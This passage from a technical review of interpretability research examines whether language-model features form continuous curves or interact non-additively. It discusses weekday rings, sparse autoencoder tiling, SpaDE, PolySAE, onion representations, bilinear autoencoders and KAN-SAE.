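However, the fitted curve includes interpolated points that the model may never produce by itself. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested whether these points are meaningful, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They moved the activation around the ring in equal steps in layer 2, near the model's input, and measured the effect on later layers and on the output. Both changed little near each of the seven weekdays and quickly in between. The regions of low sensitivity also extended inwards and outwards from the ring, like seven spokes of a wheel. Steering in layer 28 gave the smooth changes that Wurgaft and colleagues had seen, but that layer is so close to the output that a gradual change in the activation turns almost directly into a gradual change in the logits.

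Next they looked for inputs that would fill the gaps. They took sentences stating a day and one of 22 clock times, and averaged the activations for each hour. Almost all the variation among these averages (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the weekday ring. Within the plane, a clock time shifted the activation by at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring weekdays are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

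Even a small shift could matter if the model used it, so Gupta and colleagues also steered the activation for "Wednesday" in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving it up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Equally large steps outside the plane, along the direction that separates late from early times, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents the time of day, but not as a position on the weekday ring.

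Uncertainty between two days doesn't produce activations in the gaps between them either. For a sentence such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed close to the line from the centre to one day, and moved towards the centre as the two days became more equally likely.

The time-of-day experiments are the strongest part of this case because they directly test what the gaps were supposed to encode. The sensitivity measurements are harder to interpret, because Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody fully understands why low-sensitivity regions arise and that the logits of the weekday names explain much of the pattern. They also studied only one concept, and a concept with just seven values is especially likely to look discrete. Their results are strong evidence against a continuous weekday ring, but we can infer little from them about colour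 or temperature, which have real intermediate values.

The seven days still lie in a plane in calendar order, and moving the activation from one day's position to another's still changes the answer. But it is now doubtful that they form a single two-dimensional feature. If the activations lie exactly on seven spokes, we can rotate the axes so that Monday's spoke runs along the first one. The second coordinate is then zero on Mondays and nonzero on every other day, so Monday splits off as a one-dimensional feature that never occurs together with the rest. Repeating this for the other days leaves seven ordinary features with overlapping directions. A discrete ring is therefore reducible by the strict definition of Engels and colleagues. They don't require continuity, but note that it would improve the ring's score on one of their two measures. The toy network of Prieto and colleagues likewise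 produced a circle of months from twelve separate yes-or-no features.

Both descriptions treat activations as sums, and an experiment by Gupta and colleagues bears on whether they are. They took 16-token excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday, and made seven versions of each, one for every day of the week. If activations are sums, the preceding text should shift all seven versions by the same vector. Activations for the same weekday were initially scattered by 0.65 times the radius of the ring, and subtracting each excerpt's average over its seven versions reduced this to 0.23. In squared terms, a common shift accounts for about seven eighths of the scatter within the weekday plane. Context also made the ring somewhat larger or smaller, which fits a sum only if the strength of the weekday counts as part of its value.

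### What an ordinary SAE does with a curve

An SAE cannot mark a group of latents as one circle, because its dictionary is a list of separate vectors. Its penalty favors using more of these vectors than the shape requires.

Suppose that a feature contributes points on a circle of radius 1, all equally likely. Four latents with the dictionary vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) can reconstruct every point exactly. The point at 45°, (0.71, 0.71), takes a coefficient of 0.71 on each of the first two vectors, so its coefficients add up to 1.41. With eight latents spaced 45° apart, one vector points straight at it, and a single coefficient of 1 is enough. For N evenly spaced latents and exact reconstruction, the sum of the coefficients, averaged around the circle, is

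```
average sum = tan(π/N) / (π/N)
```

The sum of the latent activations, averaged over the circle, is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. The L1 penalty is λ times this sum, so adding latents keeps lowering the loss a little, even though four already reconstruct the circle perfectly. The arc on which each latent is active shrinks from 180° to 90° to 30°. A researcher who inspects the 24 latents one by one would find that each responds to a narrow arc, and might not notice that together they represent a circle.

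A ReLU encoder can only approximate the ideal coefficients for eight or 24 latents, but training gives much the same result. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on a circle. The total loss fell slowly as they added latents and levelled off only after several dozen.

They worry that this could crowd out other features. An SAE has a limited number of latents, and these will go to a common curve if covering it more finely lowers the loss by more than learning a rare feature does. In a simulation where the most frequent feature was such a curve and all others were simple on-off features, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

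Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in practice. When they let the points vary in their distance from the centre, the SAEs soon stopped adding latents. A likely reason is that the straight boundary of a ReLU latent can separate a short arc from the rest of a thin ring, but on a thick ring it also includes points farther from the centre, over a much wider range of angles. The circles that Engels and colleagues found vary in radius, so they may belong to this harmless case.

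In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish "capture", in which the same few latents are active all along a curve and span the space it occupies, from "tiling", in which different latents cover different stretches. The four-latent circle is close to capture and the 24-latent circle is tiling. They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and found that reconstructing the model's curves for concepts such as years, colours and temperature took many more latents than the number of dimensions each curve occupies. For the curve representing years, most SAEs learned some latents that respond to the last digit, and so become active every ten years, and others that respond to the decade. The reconstruction still contained the curve, but in overlapping pieces.

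### Finding curves that overlap with other features

To recover the whole curve, a researcher therefore has to work out which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents whose vectors point in similar directions. This works for the circle with 24 latents, where neighbouring vectors have an inner product of 0.97, but not for the circle with four, where they are at right angles. Engels and colleagues didn't know why they had found so few interpretable multi-dimensional features, but suggested that their grouping method might be too weak.

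Bhalla and colleagues instead group latents by when they are active. They fit an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to be active together or apart, after accounting for all the other latents. Latents that capture a curve are active together and latents that tile it tend to exclude each other, so a strong link, positive or negative, suggests that two latents belong to the same curve. In a test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, these links separated the three concepts clearly, but similarity of direction did not. Applied to a whole SAE without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected group that tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues still call grouping latents after training a workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing, which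 blurs the pattern.

Another approach does without SAEs but needs labelled examples. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, assumes that the activation is a curve or surface for the concept of interest plus an unknown vector for everything else:

```
x = φ(z) + rest
φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …
```

Here z is the labelled quantity, such as a year. The method looks for the functions of z that a weighted sum of the activation's entries predicts best, then estimates the direction that represents each function. An ordinary linear readout uses a function chosen in advance, such as the year itself.

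Modell applied this to activations in Llama 2-7b for the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and the names of 17,381 US places. The functions for release dates approximately separated the decades, and many of those for places picked out individual states. Adding a multiple of φ(z) for a chosen year to a title's activation made the model more likely to complete a sentence about its release date with a year close to the chosen one. This worked best in layers 8 and 14 and had no effect from about layer 20 on.

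This view departs little from the ordinary one, as the second line of the formula shows. A curve in several dimensions is a sum of fixed directions whose coefficients are non-linear functions of the same quantity. The curve bends because of how the network computes the coefficients, not how it combines them, and the linear representation hypothesis does not restrict how they are computed. None of this work tests whether features add. Modell's method and the analysis by Michaud and colleagues both assume that they do. Bhalla and colleagues also assume it for their theory, but say they do not claim that it holds in networks.

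### The geometry that an encoder assumes

If features have different shapes, the choice of SAE affects which ones a researcher finds. Hindupur and colleagues worked this out for three common encoders by identifying the region of activation space where each latent can be active. A latent can respond to a single concept only if its region contains that concept's activations and no others.

ReLU and JumpReLU latents have flat boundaries, so in some arrangements of concepts they cannot respond to one concept alone. Suppose that three concepts lie along one line at distances of 0, 1 and 3 from the origin. Any region on one side of a flat boundary that contains the middle concept also contains one of the others, so no such latent can respond only to the middle one. The same problem can arise when the days of the week lie on evenly spaced spokes around a centre. The point midway between a strong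 Tuesday and an equally strong Sunday lies on Monday's spoke, at 0.62 times their distance from the centre. No flat boundary can separate a Monday closer to the centre than that point from all the other days.

TopK compares latents with one another, so it can separate concepts that lie at different angles. But it keeps the same number of latents, k, for every input, so it suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions, whereas a circle spans two dimensions and a yes-or-no feature only one.

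Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder without these two restrictions, called SpaDE (short for "sparsemax distance encoder"). Each latent has a prototype p, a point in activation space, and its coefficient depends on how close the activation is to that point:

```
uᵢ = −s‖x − pᵢ‖²
z = sparsemax(u)
```

The number s sets how strongly closeness affects the coefficients. Sparsemax replaces the list u with the nearest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. In the example with three concepts, if the prototypes are at 0, 1 and 3 and s is 1, an activation at any of these points activates only that point's latent. An activation at 0.5 gives the coefficients ½, ½ and 0, so the number of active latents can vary.

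SpaDE is closer to an ordinary SAE than the formula suggests. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

```
uᵢ = 2s(pᵢ·x) − s‖pᵢ‖² − s‖x‖²
```

The last term is the same for every latent, and adding the same number to every entry of u doesn't change the output of sparsemax. The remaining terms are a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, as in a standard encoder. The added flexibility comes from the competition between latents, and the decoder remains linear.

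Hindupur and colleagues scored each latent by its F1, which is 1 if the latent is active on all examples of a concept and on nothing else. They first tested artificial clusters in a plane, some of which no straight line could separate from the others. On such a cluster, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored no more than 0.5, while the best SpaDE latent scored 1. They then tested clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, while ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE adjusted the number of active latents to the cluster.

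SpaDE's advantage carried over to trained networks. In small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, some SpaDE latents matched parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. In DINOv2, a vision model, SpaDE's best latents scored highest for all ten image classes and reached a score of 1 for a few, including French horns and gas pumps.

SpaDE would still cover a curve such as a circle with separate patches, because each of its latents responds to a small region. Hindupur and colleagues warn that it can split a concept too finely. All their tests used concepts that exclude each other, such as parts of speech or image classes. A typical activation in a language model contains many features at once, and these tests don't show how well a distance-based encoder would separate them.

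## The view that features interact when they combine

Engels and colleagues let a feature contribute a point on a circle or some other shape, but they still add the contributions up. A more radical view denies additive mixing itself. It holds that what two features write into an activation together can differ from the sum of what each writes alone:

```
x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₁f₂v
```

The vector v appears only when both features are active. *PolySAE*, an ICML 2026 paper, illustrates this with the word "Starbucks". If an SAE has one latent for "star" and another for "coffee", and both are active, the sum of their dictionary vectors does not distinguish a text about the coffee chain from one that mentions both stars and coffee. The paper's other examples include "administrators", which is more than a stem plus a suffix, and "kick the bucket".

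These examples are about language, and activations may not follow the same pattern. In Shi and colleagues' notation for the additive model, an interaction would be part of the residual, which covers noise and any structure the model leaves out. The disagreement is about how large and how systematic this residual is.

### Binding by products

The idea is older than SAEs. *PolySAE* traces it to Paul Smolensky, who proposed in 1990 that neural networks could represent structured ideas by multiplying vectors as well as adding them. Cognitive scientists were then debating whether neural networks could represent such structure.

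Adding up vectors for "dog", "man", "biter" and "bitten" can't represent "dog bites man", because "man bites dog" has the same sum. To tell the two apart, Smolensky's scheme ties each word to its role by multiplying every entry of the word's vector by every entry of the role's vector. If "dog" and "biter" are both (1, 0), and "man" and "bitten" are both (0, 1), then "dog" as the biter is (1, 0, 0, 0) and "man" as the bitten is (0, 0, 0, 1), which add up to (1, 0, 0, 1). "Man bites dog" is (0, 1, 1, 0), so the two sentences have different vectors.

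The last step is still a sum, but of word–role pairs, so anyone who counts "dog as biter" as a single feature can describe the result as additive. The scheme also needs very large vectors, since multiplying two vectors of 1,000 entries in this way gives a vector with a million.

### How PolySAE works

PolySAE adds products to an SAE at a lower cost. Its encoder has the same form as an ordinary SAE's, and only the decoder is different:

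```
p = Uᵀz
x̂ = c + C₁p + λ₂C₂p² + λ₃C₃p³
```

The matrix U turns the long list of latents z into a shorter list p. In the version for GPT-2 Small, z has 16,384 entries and p has 768, the same number as the activation. The term C₁p is an ordinary linear decoder in two steps. For the other two terms, PolySAE takes the first 64 entries of p and squares or cubes each one. The matrices C₂ and C₃ turn the results back into vectors the size of an activation. Training also sets λ₂ and λ₃, two numbers that scale the squared and cubed terms. If both are zero, the result is a standard SAE. KAN-SAE instead changes the encoder and leaves the decoder a plain sum.

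Squaring creates interactions because each entry of p mixes many latents. If one entry weights two latents by 1/√2 each, and their coefficients are 2 and 1, the entry is 3/√2 and its square is 4.5. The square would be 2 with only the first latent active and 0.5 with only the second. These add up to 2.5, so the remaining 2 comes from the interaction. It adds 2λ₂ times one column of C₂ to the reconstruction, beyond what the two latents contribute separately.

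The other 2.5 comes from the square of each latent's own coefficient, not from an interaction between latents. Doubling a latent's coefficient therefore more than doubles its contribution to this term. PolySAE could fit some activations better than an ordinary SAE because single features contribute non-linearly, even if no two features interact.

The shared list p keeps the decoder small. GPT-2's 16,384 latents form about 134 million pairs, and giving each pair its own vector would take about 100 billion numbers. PolySAE instead gives each latent 64 weights for the quadratic term, and two latents interact if they both have weight on the same entry of p. This adds about 3% to the number of parameters, but all the quadratic interactions must be mixtures of the same 64 vectors.

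### Better latents, similar reconstructions

The researchers trained PolySAEs and standard SAEs on four language models with up to about 2 billion parameters: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. They used three ways of choosing the active latents on each model, which gives 12 comparisons. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with about 64 active at a time.

PolySAE's clearest improvement is in probing. For each of six classification tasks, such as identifying a person's profession from a biography or the language of a text, the researchers used the single latent that best separated the classes as a classifier. PolySAE's average F1 was about 8 points higher. In GPT-2 with TopK, F1 rose from 67.1 to 77.9, while in Gemma, the largest model, the gain ranged from 0.7 to 4.7 points.

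Part of this gain reflects how much information a single latent contains. When the researchers allowed five latents per task, the standard SAEs improved more than the PolySAEs in 9 of the 12 comparisons. Adding these improvements to the one-latent scores reduces PolySAE's average lead to about 5.5 points. For Gemma with TopK, it puts the standard SAE 7 points ahead.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the interaction terms. The researchers tested versions of PolySAE without the low-rank restriction and without the requirement that the columns of U be at right angles. Their ablation table doesn't include a PolySAE trained the same way with λ₂ and λ₃ fixed at zero, which would isolate the effect of the interactions.

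The reconstruction results fit less well with the view that interactions are common. PolySAE's decoder can do everything a standard one can, so if activations contained large interactions that standard SAEs miss, PolySAE should reconstruct the activations better. Its error on held-out text was lower in 3 of the 12 comparisons, equal in 2 and higher in 7. The differences were mostly small, such as 0.55 against 0.52 for GPT-2 with TopK. When the researchers replaced the model's own activations with the reconstructions, both kinds of SAE preserved the model's predictions similarly well.

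*PolySAE* presents the similar error as good news, since the more interpretable latents cost little accuracy. But it also suggests one of three things about the activations:

- Interactions account for little of their variation.
- Interactions are substantial, but the standard SAE already has latents for the common compounds.
- Interactions are substantial, but 64 shared vectors are too few to capture them.

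The data don't distinguish between these. PolySAE had a higher error in seven cases even though it could have used a decoder at least as good as the standard one, so training was also imperfect. None of the three is positive evidence that activations contain much interaction.

### What the learned interactions look like

A PolySAE's extra terms don't seem to merely record which latents tend to appear together. For GPT-2, the researchers computed the strength of each pair's interaction from the PolySAE decoder's weights, and counted how often both latents were active at the same token in a million web texts. The correlation between the two was 0.06. In a standard SAE, the covariance between pairs of latents had a correlation of 0.82 with how often they appeared together.

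The low correlation rules out the simplest form of this worry. It is weaker evidence that the terms capture composition, because random weights would also have a correlation near zero. The comparison with 0.82 is also uneven, because a covariance is calculated from the latents' joint activity and so almost has to follow co-occurrence, while decoder weights don't have to.

Some of the strong interactions look meaningful. "Star" and "coffee" interact in a text about Starbucks, "genetic" and "mod" in one about genetically modified trees, and "secret" and "WikiLeaks" in one about a documentary called "WikiSecrets". The researchers selected these examples, so they also had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model, rate 70,000 of the roughly 292,000 pairs with a noticeable interaction. It scored 12% of them above 0.9 for matching a concept that combines the two latents. This figure is hard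 to interpret without the same figure for pairs that barely interact, because a language model may find a plausible combined concept for many pairs of words.

Steering could test whether GPT-2 itself uses the interactions. The researchers chose 27 compound concepts and wrote 12 prompts for each, such as one about a controversial cross-border pipeline. They steered GPT-2 with the latents for a concept's two parts and measured how high the target word ranked among its predictions. When steered with the latents for "Canada" and "oil", GPT-2 wrote about the Keystone XL pipeline if the latents came from PolySAE and the Trans Mountain pipeline if they came from a standard SAE. Compared with no steering, PolySAE's latents improved the target word's rank for 230 of the 324 prompts and worsened it for 3. They also beat the standard SAE's latents for 21 of the 27 concepts.

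However, the researchers added only the sum of the two latents' ordinary dictionary vectors, without the quadratic term. The experiment shows that PolySAE learns directions that steer GPT-2 better, but the model reached "Keystone" after a plain addition. If anything, this is evidence that a sum of two features can be enough to evoke the compound. Testing the interaction would require comparing steering with and without the vector that PolySAE assigns to the pair.

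### Positions stored as magnitudes

*PolySAE* also cites an earlier counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) studied networks that read a sequence of up to nine random tokens, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat it. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps everything it needs in a single vector, its state, which had between 48 and 1,024 entries in these networks. The smallest networks repeated 95% of the sequences without a mistake, and the larger ones repeated almost all of them.

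The researchers first expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace, or set of directions. To find these subspaces, they trained a rotation of the state that would let them copy the token at one position from one sequence into another. When this failed for the smaller networks, they repeated the search with one subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens. Storing pairs makes sense for this task because a network that has just produced one token can look up which token followed it.

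This also failed for the two smallest networks. In these networks, the researchers noticed that the gates, which control how much of the state each new token overwrites, closed gradually over the sequence. They concluded that the vector for a token has the same direction wherever the token occurs, and that the token's position determines the vector's length. They called this an "onion representation".

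Let the token "a" have the direction (1, 0) and "b" the direction (0, 1), and let the first three positions have the scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence a, b, a is then

```
1 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)
```

The largest entry identifies the first token as "a". Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0.1), which identifies the second token as "b", and subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves the final "a". The network removes the tokens one at a time in this way because each token it produces becomes its next input. No weighted sum can read the third token directly, since that token is encoded in the second decimal place.

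To test the idea, Csordás and colleagues learned one vector for each token and one set of scales for each position. They replaced a token by subtracting its scaled vector and adding the scaled vector of the new token. The table gives the share of interventions that made the network output the intended sequence:

| Size of the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
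| One subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| One subspace per neighbouring pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| One scale per position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Networks with 512 or more entries had room for a separate subspace for each position, and they learned to use one. The method with scales also works on these networks, probably because it can approximate their gates closely enough. The smallest networks have only 64 dimensions. Giving every token a different direction at every position would take about 300 directions, whereas an onion needs only 30. Networks of the same small size that did not receive their own outputs as input learned ordinary subspaces instead, so the onion code seems to depend on being able to peel off one layer at a time.

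This is a counterexample to the claim that networks represent every feature linearly, but not to additive mixing. Csordás and colleagues describe the state as a sum of scaled token vectors, and their intervention relies on this. To change a token, they add the same vector regardless of which other tokens are in the sequence. If the tokens interacted strongly, that would usually fail, yet it works more than 80% of the time even in the smallest networks. It also works 91% of the time in the network with 256 entries, which seems to store neighbouring tokens in pairs. Linear readout fails in an onion because "a in first place" and "a in third place" share a direction.

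Csordás and colleagues point out that such a code works for reading a sequence in order but not as a general memory. They have reason to believe that transformers could learn it too, but they didn't test any. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which presents 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, acknowledges the counterexample but still calls the superposition hypothesis a valuable framework. That seems reasonable, at least for additive mixing.

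### Multiplying the entries of an activation

Bilinear autoencoders also work with products, but of a different kind. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, defined each latent as the product of two weighted sums of the activation's entries:

```
zᵢ = (lᵢ·x)(rᵢ·x)
```

The decoder rebuilds a table of the products of every two entries in the activation, including each entry with itself, rather than the activation. It builds this table as a weighted sum of fixed tables, one per latent. For the activation (2.6, 0.8), which combined "cat" with the value 2 and "happy" with the value 1, the table contains 2.6² = 6.76, 0.8² = 0.64 and 2.6 × 0.8 = 2.08, which appears twice.

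Such products can't show whether features interact. The 2.6 in this example is a plain sum, with 2 from "cat" and 0.6 from "happy". Its square is

```
(2 + 0.6)² = 4 + 2.4 + 0.36
```

and the 2.4 depends on both features. Squaring a sum always produces such terms, so a bilinear autoencoder would find joint terms in perfectly additive activations. *PolySAE*, which calls this the work most closely related to its own, draws the distinction clearly: it multiplies sparse latents, while a bilinear autoencoder multiplies the entries of the activation.

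Bilinear autoencoders are more useful for finding multidimensional features. The sum of a few latents can be a function that is large in an ellipsoid or a cone, and a researcher can work out that shape from the weights alone. Dooms and Gauderis trained theirs on layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and inspected about 50 candidate shapes. Most of the concepts looked linear, but roughly half showed some further structure. For example, the first digits of years formed an off-centre circle.

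Dooms and Gauderis also compared reconstruction with a TopK SAE that had 50 active latents. After they roughly doubled the SAE's error to allow for the different target, the bilinear versions did better in most layers. They call the uncorrected comparison unfair, but even the corrected one favours their method, because they trained the SAE to reconstruct activations and then tested it on products of activations. The SAE was also limited to 50 active latents, whereas the bilinear versions had no cut-off that set latents to zero. When Dooms and Gauderis added one, they had to keep more than 500 latents active to get competitive results.

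A follow-up, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026), compared three versions of the method on the 0.8-billion-parameter model of the Qwen 3.5 series. Each latent could be the square of one weighted sum in the first version, a combination of a few such squares in the second, and any quadratic function the method could represent in the third. The error fell with each version, which is unsurprising because each allows more than the one before. A more informative result is that most latents in the second version needed no more than about five dimensions, and many needed only one.

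When Dooms and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, individual latents agreed only 15–50% from one autoencoder to the next, while the space they covered together agreed more than 90% for similar penalties. So the method seems to find the same overall structure each time, but a single latent could easily have come out differently. The method also cannot distinguish x from −x, because both have the same table of products. Dooms and colleagues consider this an advantage where a direction and its opposite encode one concept, but it would make the two unrelated features stored as +1 and −1 in the earlier example indistinguishable. They leave causal tests of the latents to future work.

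### A separate component for interactions

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, tested interactions between latents more directly. He proposes that networks store both which features are present and how they combine, so that "surprise" means something different next to "birthday" than next to "diagnosis". His experiments used an SAE with 50,000 latents on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model.

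In the first design, he trained the SAE and then a second network to predict the SAE's error from its latents. This network has a linear part, which adds up a vector for each latent, and a non-linear part built on products. The standard form of the non-linear part starts like PolySAE's quadratic term but removes the squares of single latents:

```
½[(v₁z₁ + v₂z₂)² − (v₁z₁)² − (v₂z₂)²] = v₁v₂z₁z₂
```

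With the earlier numbers, this gives ½(4.5 − 2 − 0.5) = 1, which comes entirely from the pair. This method isolates interactions more cleanly, although further layers then process the result.

The second network reduced the reconstruction error by 23%, but 95.5% of its correction was linear. Adding a linear correction to a linear decoder gives another linear decoder, so most of this improvement is not evidence that features interact. Claflin suggests that a much larger SAE could learn some of what the linear part captures.

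His second design trains all the components together. Its reconstruction error was 41% lower than the SAE's, but it was also considerably larger, with about a third of its parameters outside its own SAE. Claflin then put the reconstructions into the language model and measured how far its predictions moved from the original ones. The linear part alone reduced this distortion by 50.9%, the non-linear part alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. Claflin emphasises that the non-linear part achieves 16.5% of the total improvement (8.6 out of 51.9) with few parameters. But it adds only one percentage point once the linear part is in place, and he acknowledges that the two gains largely overlap.

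Claflin also looked for interactions in the model's behaviour. He trained another SAE on the second network and chose a latent that responded strongly to combinations of formality and emotion in a set of test sentences. When he fixed this latent at various values, the scores of formal, casual, emotional and neutral words changed in a way that did not separate into one effect of formality and one of emotion (p = 0.027). This result is suggestive but rests mainly on one latent out of 7,500. Such latents responded most strongly to words like "that" and to closing brackets, so he couldn't tell what they represent. The later layers of the language model are non-linear, so they could produce an interaction in the output even if the features in the middle layer simply add.

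### A latent for the compound

A defender of additive mixing can reply that "Starbucks", like "happy cat" earlier, is its own feature, with value f₁f₂ and direction v, and that an ordinary SAE can learn a latent for it. If v is outside the span of the other features' directions, a weighted sum of the activations gives f₁f₂ exactly, so the encoder doesn't need to multiply anything. Overlapping directions cause the same interference here as for any other feature.

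*PolySAE* largely concedes this, accepting that an SAE with enough latents can learn word parts, words and phrases side by side, and that this works well for reconstruction and intervention. But it argues that the resulting latents do not show how a compound relates to its parts. For example, a researcher who sees an active "Starbucks" latent learns nothing about "star" or "coffee".

The sparsity penalty makes this worse. Suppose w₁, w₂ and v have length one and are at right angles to each other, and both features have the value 1. An SAE could use three latents with coefficients adding up to 3, or a single latent pointing along w₁ + w₂ + v with a coefficient of √3 (about 1.73). Both give the same reconstruction, but the single latent has a lower penalty, so training favours it if the combination is common enough to justify a separate latent.

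An SAE may also merge two features that don't interact, because they often occur together. If the activation is just w₁ + w₂, the sparsity penalty is √2, or about 1.41, for one combined latent and 2 for two separate ones. Finding a "Starbucks" latent therefore doesn't show whether the network adds something extra for the pair. *PolySAE*'s criticism of standard SAEs is right on this point.

PolySAE may build a concept from parts that the network doesn't use. A language model may have learned "Starbucks" as the name of a company, without combining "star" with "coffee". In that case, a single latent for "Starbucks" is the more accurate description, and the product of "star" and "coffee" is only a compact way of writing it. "Gender reassignment surgery", which PolySAE builds from latents for "surgery" and "trans", is a more plausible example of a concept that a model builds from parts.

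The number of compounds is a more serious problem for the additive description. A hundred thousand features form about 5 billion pairs, far more than the 34 million latents in the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained. An SAE doesn't need a latent for every pair if relatively few pairs interact strongly. But the two descriptions still differ for pairs that were missing from the SAE's training data. The SAE would have no compound latent for such a pair, whereas a decoder that has learned how features combine should be able to predict the activation.

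## How KAN-SAE works and what it leaves linear

KAN-SAE changes an SAE's gate and keeps the ordinary decoder, unlike PolySAE, which changes the decoder so that latents can interact. Cheon designed KAN-SAE in 2026 for SONNY, a transformer that forecasts the weather, and was motivated by weather patterns such as blocking anticyclones, areas of high pressure that stay in one place for days and can bring heatwaves. Cheon points out that blocking doesn't simply increase with pressure. It may appear only when conditions cross a threshold, and it may saturate, meaning that it stops strengthening once fully developed. Cheon argues that a single ReLU shared by all latents is too rigid for such features and leads to dead latents, redundant latents and latents that mix several physical mechanisms.

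KAN-SAE therefore learns a separate curve for each latent. The curves come from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), a type of neural network introduced in 2024.

### The theorem and the networks named after it

In 1900, the mathematician David Hilbert asked whether functions of two variables are enough to build every continuous function of three. He expected the answer to be no. In 1957, following a result by Vladimir Arnold, Andrey Kolmogorov proved that even functions of one variable are enough, as long as addition is allowed too. If each of the n variables stays within a fixed range, every continuous function has the form

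```
f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Φ₁(s₁) + Φ₂(s₂) + … + Φₘ(sₘ)      with m = 2n + 1
sᵢ = φᵢ₁(x₁) + φᵢ₂(x₂) + … + φᵢₙ(xₙ)
```

where every Φ and φ is a continuous function of one variable. Multiplication seems to need two variables at once, for example, but xy equals ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)², which takes only sums, differences and squares.

Mathematicians call this a "superposition" theorem, but they mean the composition of functions, where one function's output becomes another's input. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example f(g(x, y), h(x, k(y, z))). This meaning is unrelated to features sharing dimensions, but the two are easy to confuse in Cheon's paper, which uses KANs and whose title refers to "linear superposition".

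Machine-learning researchers long considered the theorem useless in practice, because its one-variable functions can be too jagged for a network to learn. In *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave up exactness but kept the general idea. In an ordinary network, each connection multiplies its input by a weight, and each neuron adds its inputs and applies a fixed function such as ReLU. In a KAN, each connection applies its own learned curve, and the neurons only add. The curves are smooth, and the network can have any number of layers. Noorizadegan and colleagues stress that the theorem inspired this design but doesn't describe it. In the theorem, the inner functions φ are the same for every f, and mathematicians have proved that such universal functions cannot be smooth.

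Liu and colleagues build each curve from B-splines. Points called knots divide the range of inputs into intervals. Over these intervals lies a row of overlapping bumps, B₁, B₂ and so on, whose shapes depend only on where the knots are. The curve is a weighted sum of the bumps:

```
φ(t) = a₁B₁(t) + a₂B₂(t) + a₃B₃(t) + …
```

Training adjusts the weights a, which are the curve's control points. A cubic spline is a cubic polynomial between neighbouring knots, and each bump spans four intervals, so moving one control point changes the curve only over those four intervals. If the knots are one unit apart, the nine control points 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce a rounded ReLU. The curve starts at zero and ends as a straight line of slope 1, but its height at the ReLU's corner is 1/6 instead of 0.

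### How the claims for KANs have held up

Liu and colleagues claimed that KANs are more accurate and easier to interpret than ordinary networks, at least on small scientific problems. A person can plot every curve in a small KAN and try to recognise a formula. Liu and colleagues did this for one problem in knot theory and one in the physics of disordered materials.

*KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) soon narrowed the claim about accuracy by comparing KANs with ordinary networks of the same size. The KANs did better on seven of eight formula-fitting tasks but generally worse on images, sound, text and tabular data. With B-spline activation functions, the ordinary networks matched or beat the KANs on all eight formula tasks, but the splines helped little on images. KAN-SAE's encoder closely resembles these spline networks, since it also takes a weighted sum first and then applies a learned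 curve.

Alves and Vicente (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, tested the claim about interpretability. They trained a six-layer language model with KAN layers to chat in the character of a fish, and examined all 884,736 of its curves. With two intervals per curve, 93.3% of the 50 most active curves in each layer closely matched one of six simple formulas, usually a cubic polynomial. The share fell to 18.7% with five intervals and 13.3% with ten, although the model predicted text about equally well. The simple formulas were therefore mostly a product of using so few intervals. Researchers can still usefully inspect and remove individual curves, but Alves and Vicente found no consistent advantage over ordinary networks on language benchmarks. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that KANs cost more to train and that nobody has convincingly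 demonstrated them at the scale of large language models.

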